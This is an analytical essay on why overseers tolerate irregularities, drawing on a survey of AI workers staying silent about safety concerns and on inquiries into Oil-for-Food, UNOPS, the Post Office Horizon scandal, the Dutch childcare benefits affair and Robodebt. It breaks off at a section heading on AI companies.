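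A senior data analyst said that in fields such as finance and insurance, analysts choose which facts about customers a model will use, and that choice affects both how much money the model makes and how unfairly it treats some groups. They present several options to senior leaders, who choose mainly by profitability. The analyst said that even when staff spotted bias, correcting it was often not a priority.

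If this account is accurate, the options reached the leaders, so filtering can't explain their choice. But they may not have tolerated an irregularity, because a model can treat groups differently without breaking the law or company rules, and making it fairer to one group may make it less accurate for others. The analyst also had to infer the leaders' reasons from their financial targets. We would need to know what the leaders were told about bias in the options, and whether any option was illegal, to judge them.

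Some of the other professionals had identified bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed their concerns before. McCormack and colleagues don't say how many were in this position or whether the dismissals were about cost.

Employees may also have good reason to want a favourable report. Interviewees said that company bonuses often depended on goals such as getting systems certified, so employees could profit from doing the minimum or even lying. In some cases outside auditors discussed their findings with a company before writing anything official, which gave it time to settle problems before they were recorded. Two interviewees, both in IT or cyber security, said auditors faced financial pressure to approve the companies that paid them. A bonus or fee that depends on a clean result is close to personal gain, even without a bribe. The executive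 then receives a certificate, much as the vaccination donors received their forms.

### A survey about keeping quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey produced in October 2026 by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In the survey, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist, and 40 per cent feared losing shares in the company.

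This is weak evidence about how AI companies treat safety. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would count an engineer who thought a sales presentation exaggerated a product's speed and said nothing, or someone who had raised 20 concerns and kept one to himself. Nobody can treat 82 per cent as a figure for the industry without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them. About 72 per cent of respondents also said they would support a pause in work on AI capability. Either such worry is very common among AI workers, or worried people were more willing to take part.

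The answers about shares are still worth following up, because they describe a pressure that the vaccination workers and UN staff don't face. An employee may have shares worth several years' pay that she forfeits if she leaves too early. Even if she doesn't expect to be dismissed, she may stay quiet because she thinks a quarrel might make her want to leave before the shares are hers.

### How silence and inaction feed each other

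An employee who says nothing and an overseer who does nothing may leave the same fault in place, but the employee usually has no power to correct it. The overseer has that power, but he hasn't tolerated the fault if no sign of it reached him, unless he helped cause the silence.

A director can discourage warnings without telling anyone to hide anything. When leaders dismiss one finding of bias, the analyst may not bring them the next. After a few years the files may contain no warnings, and a new director could read them all and honestly conclude that the models are fair. Formal protection may not reassure staff either. U4 cites research by Hunt-Matthes and Gallo which found that the UN Ethics Office rejected 96 per cent of applications for whistleblower protection between 2006 and 2016. Some may have deserved rejection, but an employee deciding whether to report something would notice the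 rejection rate.

When a warning has to pass through several people, a little extra caution from each can greatly reduce the number of warnings that reach the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people stand between an inspector and the director, and each passes on 80 per cent of the warnings they receive. About 33 out of every 100 will reach the director. If the director loses his temper with someone who brings bad news, and each of the five then passes on only 60 per cent, about 8 will.

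Silence also makes it easier for the director to do nothing. If he hears one complaint about a supplier when a dozen people have doubts, he may reasonably take it for a personal quarrel. The complainant and the others then see that nothing has happened, and the others become less likely to speak up. In a company like Peter's, a manager might even take the lack of complaints as proof that other teams have checked.

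This complicates the earlier test for filtering. If warnings get lost because the reporting chain is long, replacing the director should make no difference, but if staff were holding back because of him, more warnings should arrive soon after he leaves. If his successor acts on them, that is some reason to think the earlier inaction was due to the staff's silence. A successor who receives them all and still does nothing probably has a motive for tolerating the irregularities.

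### What people can report about their motives

Interviewees are most useful on matters that someone else could check. For example, a company's records would show whether bonuses depend on certification, and UNICEF's rules would show who may read an investigation report. Interviewees' motives are harder to check. As Alvesson and colleagues point out, the reasons people give may reveal little about their real ones, and interviewees may exaggerate how hard it was to find something out in order to justify not trying. People who most want to avoid a subject are also the least likely to agree to an interview about it.

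Some motives are easier to admit than others. An overseer who admitted taking money to ignore irregularities would be confessing to a crime, so the absence of such confessions from interviews is very weak evidence of how common bribery is. Fear for one's career attracts sympathy, and concern for a programme is flattering. Interviews and surveys will therefore tend to make these two motives look more important than personal gain, whether or not they are.

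Sincere answers can also be wrong. Alvesson and colleagues note that people sometimes blame their silence on fear of the consequences when there is no sign that management punishes anyone. Such fear can still keep people quiet, so a survey that finds it does reveal something about the staff, but it doesn't show that their managers are vindictive. Much of the testimony from AI companies also comes from people below the overseer, who can report what a leader did with a warning but can only guess why.

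Researchers learn more when they can compare what people say with what they do as the stakes change. Few federal employees would volunteer in an interview that they were holding down their salaries to keep a job option open, but payroll records showed that some were. AI companies that log employees' concerns could similarly test the claim that fear of losing shares keeps employees quiet. If it does, the same people should raise more concerns in the months after their shares vest than in the months before.

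## Inquiries into two United Nations programmes

Official investigators, unlike interviewers, can often compare a person's account with the letters and invoices that person handled. The Independent Inquiry Committee did this for the Oil-for-Food Programme, which the UN ran in Iraq from 1995 to 2003. The UN set up the committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The committee reviewed 10 million documents and conducted thousands of interviews, according to U4. In the 2020s, UN investigators and judges examined a much smaller programme at the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which had lent money for houses and wind farms.

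### How Iraq got cash out of Oil-for-Food

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Security Council sanctions cut off most of Iraq's trade. The Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil again, but buyers had to pay into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq could spend the money only on food, medicine and other necessities. Iraq still chose its customers and suppliers, and it used that power to collect money outside the account.

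Iraq sold its oil a little below the market price, so buyers could resell it at a profit. From late 2000, Iraq demanded a share of that profit, which buyers paid as a surcharge. MEMRI (2005), an American institute that monitors Middle Eastern media, puts the surcharge at 10 to 50 cents a barrel. At 30 cents, the buyer of a million barrels would owe Iraq $300,000.

Suppliers of humanitarian goods inflated their contracts to pay kickbacks to Iraq. A firm selling trucks worth $1 million might charge $1.1 million, collect the full price from the UN account and send the extra $100,000 to an account that Iraq controlled. Suppliers disguised the kickbacks as service fees or hid them in unit prices. Under both schemes, money that should have paid for food and medicine went to the Iraqi government.

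The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes the committee's final figures as $228.8 million in surcharges and $1.55 billion in kickbacks, about $1.8 billion in total. The kickbacks involved the contracts of 2,253 companies and the surcharges those of 139. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive Fraud in Iraq Oil Program*, more than half of the 4,500 companies that did business with Iraq under the programme paid surcharges or kickbacks.

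### Who saw the signs

UN officials learned about the surcharges in October and November 2000, almost as soon as they began, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme*. In December, Iraq halted its exports under the programme. The UN's oil experts told buyers that nobody had authorised a surcharge, but Iraq kept collecting it.

Retroactive pricing eventually made the surcharges hard to pay. The Security Council's sanctions committee had to approve the price of Iraqi oil, and American and British diplomats began to withhold their approval until tankers had loaded. The approved price then stayed close to the market price, leaving buyers little profit to share with Iraq.

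The kickbacks were visible in the contracts, which went to the programme office and, in many cases, on to the sanctions committee. MEMRI reports that committee members held up hundreds of contracts for goods that might have had a military use. They clearly read some contracts carefully, but they were looking for weapons. U4 says the inflated prices were noticeable and the oversight bodies did nothing about them. That may be true, but a price 10 per cent too high is easy to overlook when a reviewer is checking whether a pump could help make chemical weapons.

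The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, also had its own auditors, who wrote 58 reports on the programme. The UN published them only after the scandal broke. U4 adds that officials ignored or undermined reports from whistleblowers, and it quotes the committee's finding that a lack of money and of Iraqi visas limited the follow-up. U4 regards this as a sign of an organisation protecting itself from bad news. The lack of visas is weak evidence of that, because Iraq could refuse them. In that case the UN was, in Holland's terms, unable to enforce its rules, whether or not it wanted to.

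The lack of money is harder to excuse. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005) examined the account that paid for running the programme. That account received 2.2 per cent of the oil revenue, which would come to about $1.4 billion on a programme of $64 billion.

### Why they left Iraq alone

Benon Sevan, who ran the programme office, is the overseer most clearly linked to personal gain. Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee concluded in its *Third Interim Report* (2005) that he had asked Iraq to allocate oil to a small trading company and had secretly received nearly $150,000 from the proceeds. Sevan denied it. American prosecutors charged him in 2007, but he had gone to Cyprus and never stood trial.

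If the committee was right, Sevan had good reason not to annoy Iraq. But the alleged payments were for help with oil allocations and can't explain why other officials and diplomats, whom nobody accused of taking anything, also did so little about the kickbacks.

Many of those officials may have tolerated known risks because they wanted to keep the programme going, as U4 thinks they did. Iraq's halt to oil exports in December 2000 shows that they had reason to fear an interruption, because without oil sales there was no money for food. The history of the surcharges also fits this explanation up to a point, because retroactive pricing could curb them without stopping the programme. However, we can infer little from it about what the Secretariat wanted, because retroactive pricing was used by American and British diplomats, who would have been glad to see the Iraqi government get less money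 anyway.

Smuggling brought Iraq far more than the $1.8 billion it received from surcharges and kickbacks. A summary of the committee's findings on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, puts the value of oil smuggled outside the programme at $10.99 billion, about six times as much. MEMRI gives a total of $10.2 billion in illicit income from all sources between 1997 and 2003, which would leave about $8.4 billion for smuggling. The $10.99 billion presumably includes smuggling from before the programme started.

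This trade could be discovered without an audit. Thousands of trucks crossed the border with little or no inspection, and MEMRI mentions trade agreements between Iraq and the governments of Jordan, Egypt, Turkey and Syria. The UN's inspectors had authority only over goods bought or sold under the programme, so they can't be said to have tolerated the rest. The Security Council's members, however, could have pushed for wider inspections or put pressure on Iraq's neighbours.

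Diplomats had political reasons to ignore the tankers. Jordan and Turkey were American allies whose economies had suffered from the sanctions, and the sanctions could hardly work without some cooperation from Iraq's neighbours. A diplomat could therefore ignore the tankers to preserve the sanctions, a motive much like wanting to keep a programme running. He could also ignore them just to avoid a quarrel with an ally. None of the four explanations covers this second motive very well, because the benefit goes to his country and he may gain nothing himself.

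The Secretariat and the Council could also each regard the other as responsible. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the committee's final report criticised both for failing to monitor the programme. They were a little like the engineers and product managers who each thought somebody else made the decisions.

### UNOPS and the houses nobody built

UNOPS earns its own income by managing projects for governments and other UN agencies. Its reserves grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021, according to *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge* (Lynch, 2025). Its leaders also wanted it to invest, and through an initiative called S3i they planned to help finance more than a million affordable homes, along with wind farms, in six countries.

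Vitaly Vanshelboim, the deputy executive director and later the head of S3i, found the partners. According to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), UNOPS put $58.8 million into three companies connected to one British businessman, David Kendrick, and $3.3 million into a fourth venture connected to him. The loans were unsecured, and the borrowers defaulted in April 2022. The agency's chief financial officer later told the judges that no houses had been built.

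Vanshelboim had to take his proposals to a review committee, and Grete Faremo, the executive director, made the final decision. The judges found that the committee was not truly independent. Vanshelboim supervised most of its members, rushed them and, by their account, became angry when they questioned him. Few of them knew how to assess such investments, and they didn't hire anyone who did. He gave them very few documents for some proposals and an overwhelming number for others.

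Faremo told investigators that she trusted Vanshelboim and was "never deep in the operational details". Colleagues credited him with saving UNOPS from bankruptcy years earlier, and many called him "Mr. UNOPS".

U4 reports that staff raised concerns and someone filed a formal whistleblower complaint in 2019, but that the agency's leaders ignored or silenced them. The internal audit and investigation unit reported to the executive director, so an auditor with doubts about S3i would have had to take them to the person who had approved its deals. An outside audit committee had no enforcement power and mostly received progress updates.

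Donors also received incomplete information. Norway's foreign ministry received an alert but failed to act, which U4 attributes to the ministry's reliance on what UNOPS had told it. This explains only part of the failure, because a donor that has received an alert knows enough to ask for more information and can withhold money until it gets an answer.

UNOPS's senior leaders took about two years after the 2019 complaint to do anything substantial, but they acted before the scandal became public. They ordered audits in 2021, and Vanshelboim went on administrative leave that year. The news website Devex and Mukesh Kapila, whom U4 describes as a whistleblower, exposed the affair in 2022, and Faremo resigned.

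Finland, which hosted the S3i office, froze funding to UN agencies in response to the public scandal over lost money. This looks like the "transparency penalty" that UN agencies say they fear, but Finland might have been more forgiving if UNOPS had reported the problem itself in 2019.

### What the courts have found about personal gain

The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, after concluding that he and his family had received benefits worth at least $3.1 million from Kendrick. He admits to several of the arrangements. They included sponsorship of his son's tennis career and an agreement for interest-free loans of up to $500,000 a year, which he did not have to repay until after he left the UN. In March 2019, 14 months after signing that agreement, he wrote in a note for the files that he knew of no conflict of interest involving Kendrick's housing company.

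In October 2024 the UN Dispute Tribunal found that he had committed fraud against UNOPS. The judges called the benefits illegal gratuities and said proof of an explicit exchange would have made them bribes. They held him liable for the $58.8 million but not for $4.8 million in interest and fees, because UNOPS would not have made the loans if he had disclosed his conflict of interest.

A year later, a Spanish court ordered his extradition to the United States. According to Newsday, the order covers three of six charges, including bribery, and the court described a "corrupt relationship" with Kendrick from 2015 to 2023. The alleged bribes total at least $2 million, according to Reuters' *Spanish court orders ex-UN official extradited to US in bribery case* (2025). The order established only that there was enough evidence for a trial. It was open to appeal and needed the Spanish government's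 approval.

Vanshelboim maintains that the investments were a corporate decision by UNOPS, which lost the money by withdrawing too early. *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025) lists his appeal as still under deliberation at the end of October 2025, after the judges referred it to a full bench.

These findings explain why Vanshelboim promoted the deals, but not why others let them through. His colleagues apparently didn't know about his arrangements with Kendrick, so they can't have tolerated them. But they could see that UNOPS was making large, unsecured loans to companies connected to one man, and that nobody with the right expertise had checked them. The accounting firm KPMG later found that UNOPS had invested without adequate due diligence. If anyone tolerated an irregularity, it was this lending without proper checks. No court has found that Faremo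 or the review committee gained from it, and Lynch reports that Faremo has not faced charges.

### The two cases and the four explanations

| Explanation | Oil-for-Food | UNOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Personal gain | Volcker's committee linked the programme's director to it, but not most other overseers | The tribunal found that the man proposing the deals gained, but made no such finding about those who approved them |
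| Career incentive | Little direct evidence | S3i was the leaders' own strategy, so its failure would reflect on them, but nobody has shown that this influenced them |
| Keeping the programme running | Plausible for the Secretariat, since Iraq had halted exports once already | Weak, since refusing the loans would not have interrupted any existing service |
| Filtering | Possible for the kickbacks, but not for the smuggling | Fits the audit committee and the donors, but less well the leaders who had the 2019 complaint |

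Trust also mattered at UNOPS, and it fits none of the explanations neatly. If Faremo trusted her deputy and suspected nothing, she was at worst negligent by Sarch's standard. Chris Lu, a former American ambassador to the UN who worked on the case, told Lynch there had been gross negligence at the highest levels "at a minimum". Faremo's handling of the 2019 complaint would be a good place to look for signs of wilful ignorance.

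### What inquiries can't show

Warnings are easier to spot when you know the outcome. Volcker's investigators knew about the kickbacks before they opened the files, and could search 10 million documents for signs of them. An official reviewing contracts in 2001 had no reason to think that one price mattered more than another. A fairer test would be to give experienced officials the same contracts, without telling them what happened, and see how many raise concerns.

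Inquiries also examine failures almost exclusively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseers of 200 programmes each ignore a serious complaint, and 10 of the programmes end in scandal. Inquiries into those 10 would find an ignored complaint every time, although 95 per cent of the ignored complaints led to no scandal. They also wouldn't examine the overseers who acted promptly. It may have contributed to UNOPS's trouble that its auditors reported to its executive director, but to judge that, we would need to know how many agencies with the same arrangement had no such trouble.

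Witnesses often have good reasons to say they didn't know. U4 opens its paper with President Reagan, who said he was "poorly informed" about the money his administration secretly sent to rebels in Nicaragua. U4 calls this a calculated performance, but an honest president whose staff had hidden it from him would have said the same. Faremo likewise has an interest in showing that she knew little, while Vanshelboim has an interest in showing that everyone decided together. The judges accepted his claim that she had the final say, but did not accept that this excused him.

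Inquiries probably make personal gain look more important than it is, while interviews make it look less important. Bribes can leave evidence such as bank deposits, credit card bills and an email from an official's son, astonished at his tennis sponsorship. An official who keeps quiet to protect a programme or a career may leave no evidence.

An inquiry's terms can also exclude the question of who else was responsible. The Dispute Tribunal had to decide what Vanshelboim owed. Its judges said that Faremo's "extraordinary deferral" to him might make her liable for the losses too, and that some members of the review committee had been less than diligent. They did not decide whether anyone else was liable, because that was not part of the case.

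## Inquiries into automated decisions by public bodies

The two UN programmes lost money to people who cheated them. In Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, public bodies used automated systems to claim money from people who often did not owe it. In each country, someone pointed out the fault years before the claims stopped.

Such faults are easy to tolerate because false debts are counted as money recovered, so an overseer who looks only at the totals could see results improve as the mistakes multiply. Officials may also take complaints for excuses, because they come from people the system has marked as cheats or debtors.

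### Post Office Horizon

The British government owns the Post Office, but subpostmasters run many of its branches as their own businesses. By 1999 branches across the country were using Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office made subpostmasters pay the difference. Suppose a customer pays in £500 and Horizon records the payment twice. The accounts then show £500 more than the till contains, and the subpostmaster has to find £500 or face an accusation of theft. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

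*Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), by the law firm Freeths, dates the first errors in Horizon to 1996, before the national launch. Later warnings came from subpostmasters. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its current chair, Nigel Railton, admits that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports his finding that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon had faults, but still "maintained the fiction" that its figures were never wrong. This severe criticism leaves open whether any one executive knew about the faults, took care not to find out, or was careless.

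Executives had at least two reasons to leave Horizon alone. Freeths says the Post Office took millions of pounds from subpostmasters for supposed shortfalls and simply noted the profit. Admitting a fault would also have cast doubt on every conviction that relied on Horizon's figures, and each new conviction made a fault harder to admit. The bank regulator in Boot and Thakor's model has the same problem, since she can't act without exposing an earlier mistake. This is an argument from the Post Office's position, not a finding about any particular person.

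The cost of waiting came much later. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, or roughly £120,000 each on average, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. An executive who kept quiet in 2003 could expect to leave long before anyone had to pay this compensation.

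Civil servants represented the government as the Post Office's owner, and the inquiry has not yet published its findings on what they knew. The first volume covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Five more will tell the history in chronological order, and Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that he was still some months from finishing them. He had sent warning letters to the people he criticises in volumes 2 and 3, who can reply before he decides whether to change or drop a criticism. Police are waiting for the full report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

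The later volumes should be most useful in showing what information reached the civil servants. If the Post Office only assured them that Horizon was sound, the officials may have been too trusting, as Norway's foreign ministry was with UNOPS. If someone sent them evidence of particular faults and they asked no questions, they would look more like the director who tells his inspector not to check the other suppliers.

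### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents could claim a childcare allowance, but they had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't show that they had paid their whole share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,000, and a mother can prove that she paid only €900 of her €1,000 share. She would owe the state €9,000 under this "all-or-nothing" rule, but only €100 under the proportional rule that some officials wanted.

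The tax authority used risk profiles based on demographic data to help choose whom to investigate, and it often stopped and reclaimed benefits automatically. Automation let it apply the policy faster and to more people, but the policy was harsh because of the all-or-nothing rule. An estimated 26,000 parents were victims over ten years, according to Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021).

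Officials had several chances to change course, which van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026), in *Overlooking the obvious?*, reconstruct from documents and from the transcripts of 35 parliamentary hearings:

- In 2012 and 2013, members of parliament, childcare associations and journalists objected to full repayment in a case involving a daycare business called Appelbloesem. The tax authority and the social affairs ministry discussed the objections and decided that the law only needed better explanation.
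- In 2014, another case led some tax officials to propose proportional repayment. Their superiors took this to the ministry. Officials there and at the tax authority kept the rule, because they didn't want to give the impression that childcare was free.
- From November 2016, the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of about 300 families. Both he and an internal inquiry concluded that the tax authority had acted wrongly and that parents deserved compensation. Managers treated the matter as an isolated incident, and large-scale recovery continued.

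Ministers and their ministries had something to lose by relaxing the rule. A scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarians had led politicians to demand toughness, and a minister who softened the rule might have looked weak. The tax authority also set up special investigation teams, and the ministries counted on the savings as income, so a more lenient rule would have left a gap in their budgets.

A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and a second inquiry reported in 2024. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs in 2014, testified that nobody had come to him to plead for a change. A junior minister responsible for the tax authority said that tax officials might have had a "tummy ache" about the policy, but that no memo mentioning it had reached him.

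### Inaction without an intention to ignore

Van der Heijden and Kuipers think a government can ignore warnings like these without anyone meaning to. They want to explain policy inaction, a pattern of not intervening when officials have the power to do so and a workable alternative exists. Continuing a harmful policy counts as inaction, so the tax authority's failure to stop reclaiming benefits qualifies, even though it reclaimed them energetically.

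The analysis starts from Herbert Simon's idea of decision premises, which are what people in an organisation take as given when they make a decision. An analyst in a labour market unit who hears about a new problem will ask what it means for employment, because that is her job. She may set aside a report about families in debt without deciding that their debts don't matter.

Van der Heijden and Kuipers describe four ways in which such premises lead to inaction:

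1. **Fixed goals.** Politicians repeat an aim until officials stop questioning it. In the Dutch case the aim was to fight fraud, along with the motto that childcare is not free.
2. **Specialised units.** An organisation builds the aim into its teams and targets. A team set up to find fraud looks at parents as possible fraudsters.
3. **Hierarchy.** Each level passes on only what seems important. The tax authority's concerns could enter the social affairs ministry only at the fourth rung, and they lost urgency as they climbed.
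4. **Rigid roles.** The tax authority thought it was only carrying out the law, while the ministry thought that hardship among parents was a problem of implementation. Each could regard the problem as the other's.

Organisations may filter out warnings, but officials may also fail to act on the warnings they receive. An official may read about a family's debts and file the report under "incidents" because nothing in his job makes it a reason to change the law. More information wouldn't help him as much as a different job description, or a colleague responsible for looking after the families.

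The theory explains the 2014 decision less well. Officials discussed a workable alternative and rejected it for a political reason. Fixed goals may explain why they found that reason convincing, but the officials can't have overlooked the problem. By the standard used here, they tolerated it, and only the minister may have been unaware of it.

Much of the evidence for the theory also comes from people defending themselves. Van der Heijden and Kuipers sorted testimony by the reasons witnesses gave and took statements such as "we are only executing" as signs of how lines of accountability shaped decisions, but a witness trying to escape blame would say the same thing. They also study a second Dutch case, the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen. After a quake in 2012, the mining regulator told the economics minister to end extraction there as quickly as possible, yet extraction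 rose over the next two years. When a senior director from the ministry told the inquiry that serving safety interests was not his job, he may have been describing a real blind spot or making an excuse for it.

The fourth mechanism also involves motive, since people who hide behind their roles are avoiding responsibility. Van der Heijden and Kuipers accept that deliberate and accidental inaction are hard to separate in practice, and that people in both of their case studies often acted intentionally, but they claim that the collective result was largely unintended. They also chose two known failures to develop a theory so, like the UN inquiries, they leave out organisations that did respond to warnings.

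Robodebt is a better test, because investigators there found out what some officials did with a warning after they had understood it.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied figures for whole years. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly earnings equally among the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for proof that the person had not under-reported, and it demanded money from anyone who did not supply it.

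A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. In this example, recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Her earnings for the year total $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
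|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | $450 |

She reported everything correctly, but she appears to owe $5,850 (13 × $450). If she had earned the same amount every fortnight, the average would have matched her reports and she would not have appeared to owe anything. But people often claim benefits because they have lost work, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was used on.

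The department's mistake was to treat an average as proof when people didn't or couldn't answer. The average could have been a sensible way to choose whom to question. Some claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have to find payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. According to Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless*, the scheme unlawfully raised $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, which works out to about $4,000 each.

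### What happened to the legal advice

The Department of Human Services delivered benefits, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services produced legal advice that averaging, which was central to the scheme, might not be consistent with social security law.

In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised the two departments to develop the proposal. It went to a Cabinet committee in March inside one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The version ministers approved didn't mention averaging or the legal problem.

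Mark Withnell, then in charge of "business integrity" at the Department of Human Services, had helped to write the proposal. He later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had reworded it to pretend there would be no averaging, though he had always known there would be. The commission found that he had intentionally misled officials at the policy department. If they believed him, they had reason to think he had dealt with their objection.

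By the end of 2016, the press was reporting on inaccurate debts and suggesting that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation, and officials met his staff on 16 January 2017. The 2023 Royal Commission into the scheme found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the policy department, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice at that meeting.

The Ombudsman later received the 2014 advice in a document that combined it with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission considered the new advice wrong and found that somebody had pressured the lawyer who wrote it. According to the accompanying explanation, the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and the use of averaging had since changed. The original instructions to the lawyers would have shown that this was false, but the Royal Commission found that officials, including Wilson, deliberately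 withheld them.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department resumed it after a pause. He had asked the right question and received a false answer. He might have pressed for the instructions, but it would be unfair to say he tolerated an irregularity that officials had disguised.

Doubts about the scheme's lawfulness came up again in 2018, when the head of the Department of Human Services raised them with its chief lawyer. The scheme continued until after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The government then cancelled the debts and repaid what it had wrongly collected, about five years after the first legal advice.

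### Findings about named officials

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had just begun work: Withnell, Wilson, Morrison, the former department head Kathryn Campbell, and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. By June 2024 the Public Service Commission, which can discipline officials, had found breaches by seven current or former public servants and was still investigating seven more people.

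The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its explanation that it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence, and that repeated investigations would be oppressive for those involved. These can be good reasons not to investigate. But the commission began an investigation in April 2025, and it obtained new evidence when Withnell made admissions that he had not made to the Royal Commission.

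In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in any corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). The findings against Withnell and Wilson were for misleading other public officials and didn't involve payment, so "corrupt" is slightly misleading for readers who think of bribes.

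The commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses before the commission have to answer questions, and in exchange prosecutors can't use the answers against them. Investigators who want to learn what an official knew may therefore have to give up the chance to use his answer in court. The commission thought that, without those answers, there would be reasonable doubt about Withnell's state of mind.

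The two commissions also disagreed about some of the people involved. The Royal Commission found that Halbert knowingly misled the Ombudsman, or at least that her conduct had that effect. It also referred Morrison over the allegation that he knowingly allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission cleared both of corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result and said the evidence supported his account that averaging was a longstanding practice.

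### Robodebt as a test of policy inaction

Van der Heijden and Kuipers mention Robodebt only in passing, as another case in which recovering taxpayers' money took priority over fair procedure. Much of Robodebt's history fits their theory. According to the ANU Policy Brief *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, the Department of Human Services could meet demands for savings only by extending its checks on recipients, as officials had been doing for 30 years. The brief draws on *Not my debt*, in which Priergaard also blames budget rules and the divide between policy and delivery.

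Morrison's point about longstanding practice also fits the theory. If officials had used averages for years, a minister or a new manager might see the scheme as a larger, faster version of a familiar practice and never ask whether it was lawful. Averaging would then be a decision premise in Simon's sense. The theory can explain why many people wanted the scheme and why few of them thought to question its method.

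That explanation can't account for the rewording. If Withnell's unit had considered the advice irrelevant, he could have left the description of averaging in the proposal and ignored the lawyers. He removed the description because he understood that it would matter to readers. Wilson's dealings with the Ombudsman are similar, since people only need to invent a reason why old advice no longer applies if they recognise that it might still apply.

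Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* argues that the division between the two departments created strategic ignorance and that the legal advice was "filtered out". This is partly right, because one department had the legal expertise while the other wrote the proposal, which allowed a single official to keep the advice from the Cabinet. But he still had to act to withhold it. A different structure might have made the deception harder, for example by sending the lawyers' own summary to ministers, but it wouldn't have removed the reason for it.

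"Wilful ignorance", in Sarch's sense, means avoiding knowledge. The commissions found that Withnell and Wilson already had the knowledge, and they kept it from others, so the term doesn't describe their conduct either. The people above them may have been ignorant, wilfully or otherwise, but the two officials' deception makes it harder to tell. Someone who never saw the word "averaging" in a Cabinet document may still have wondered how a computer could find so many debts.

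Their motives are less certain. Pressure to find savings is a plausible motive for Withnell, and by 2017 an admission would have embarrassed the government and both departments. An opinion article, Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, links a promised saving of $1 billion to Morrison's promotion to treasurer in 2015 and notes that Campbell later became head of the foreign affairs department. Such promotions could teach other officials that savings are rewarded, but they don't show that anyone ignored a warning to get promoted. Career incentives and a wish to keep the scheme running would each have led officials to hide the advice.

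The two explanations also lead to different views of whether Robodebt could happen again. The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals for improving budget submissions and dealings with the Ombudsman. Those changes address deception, but the ANU brief argues that they can't prevent another Robodebt unless the government also changes how it demands savings and brings policy and delivery closer together. The brief seems right about the pressure, because a department that must find savings and can look in only one place will give its next manager the same reason to leave something out.

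## Reported cases at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

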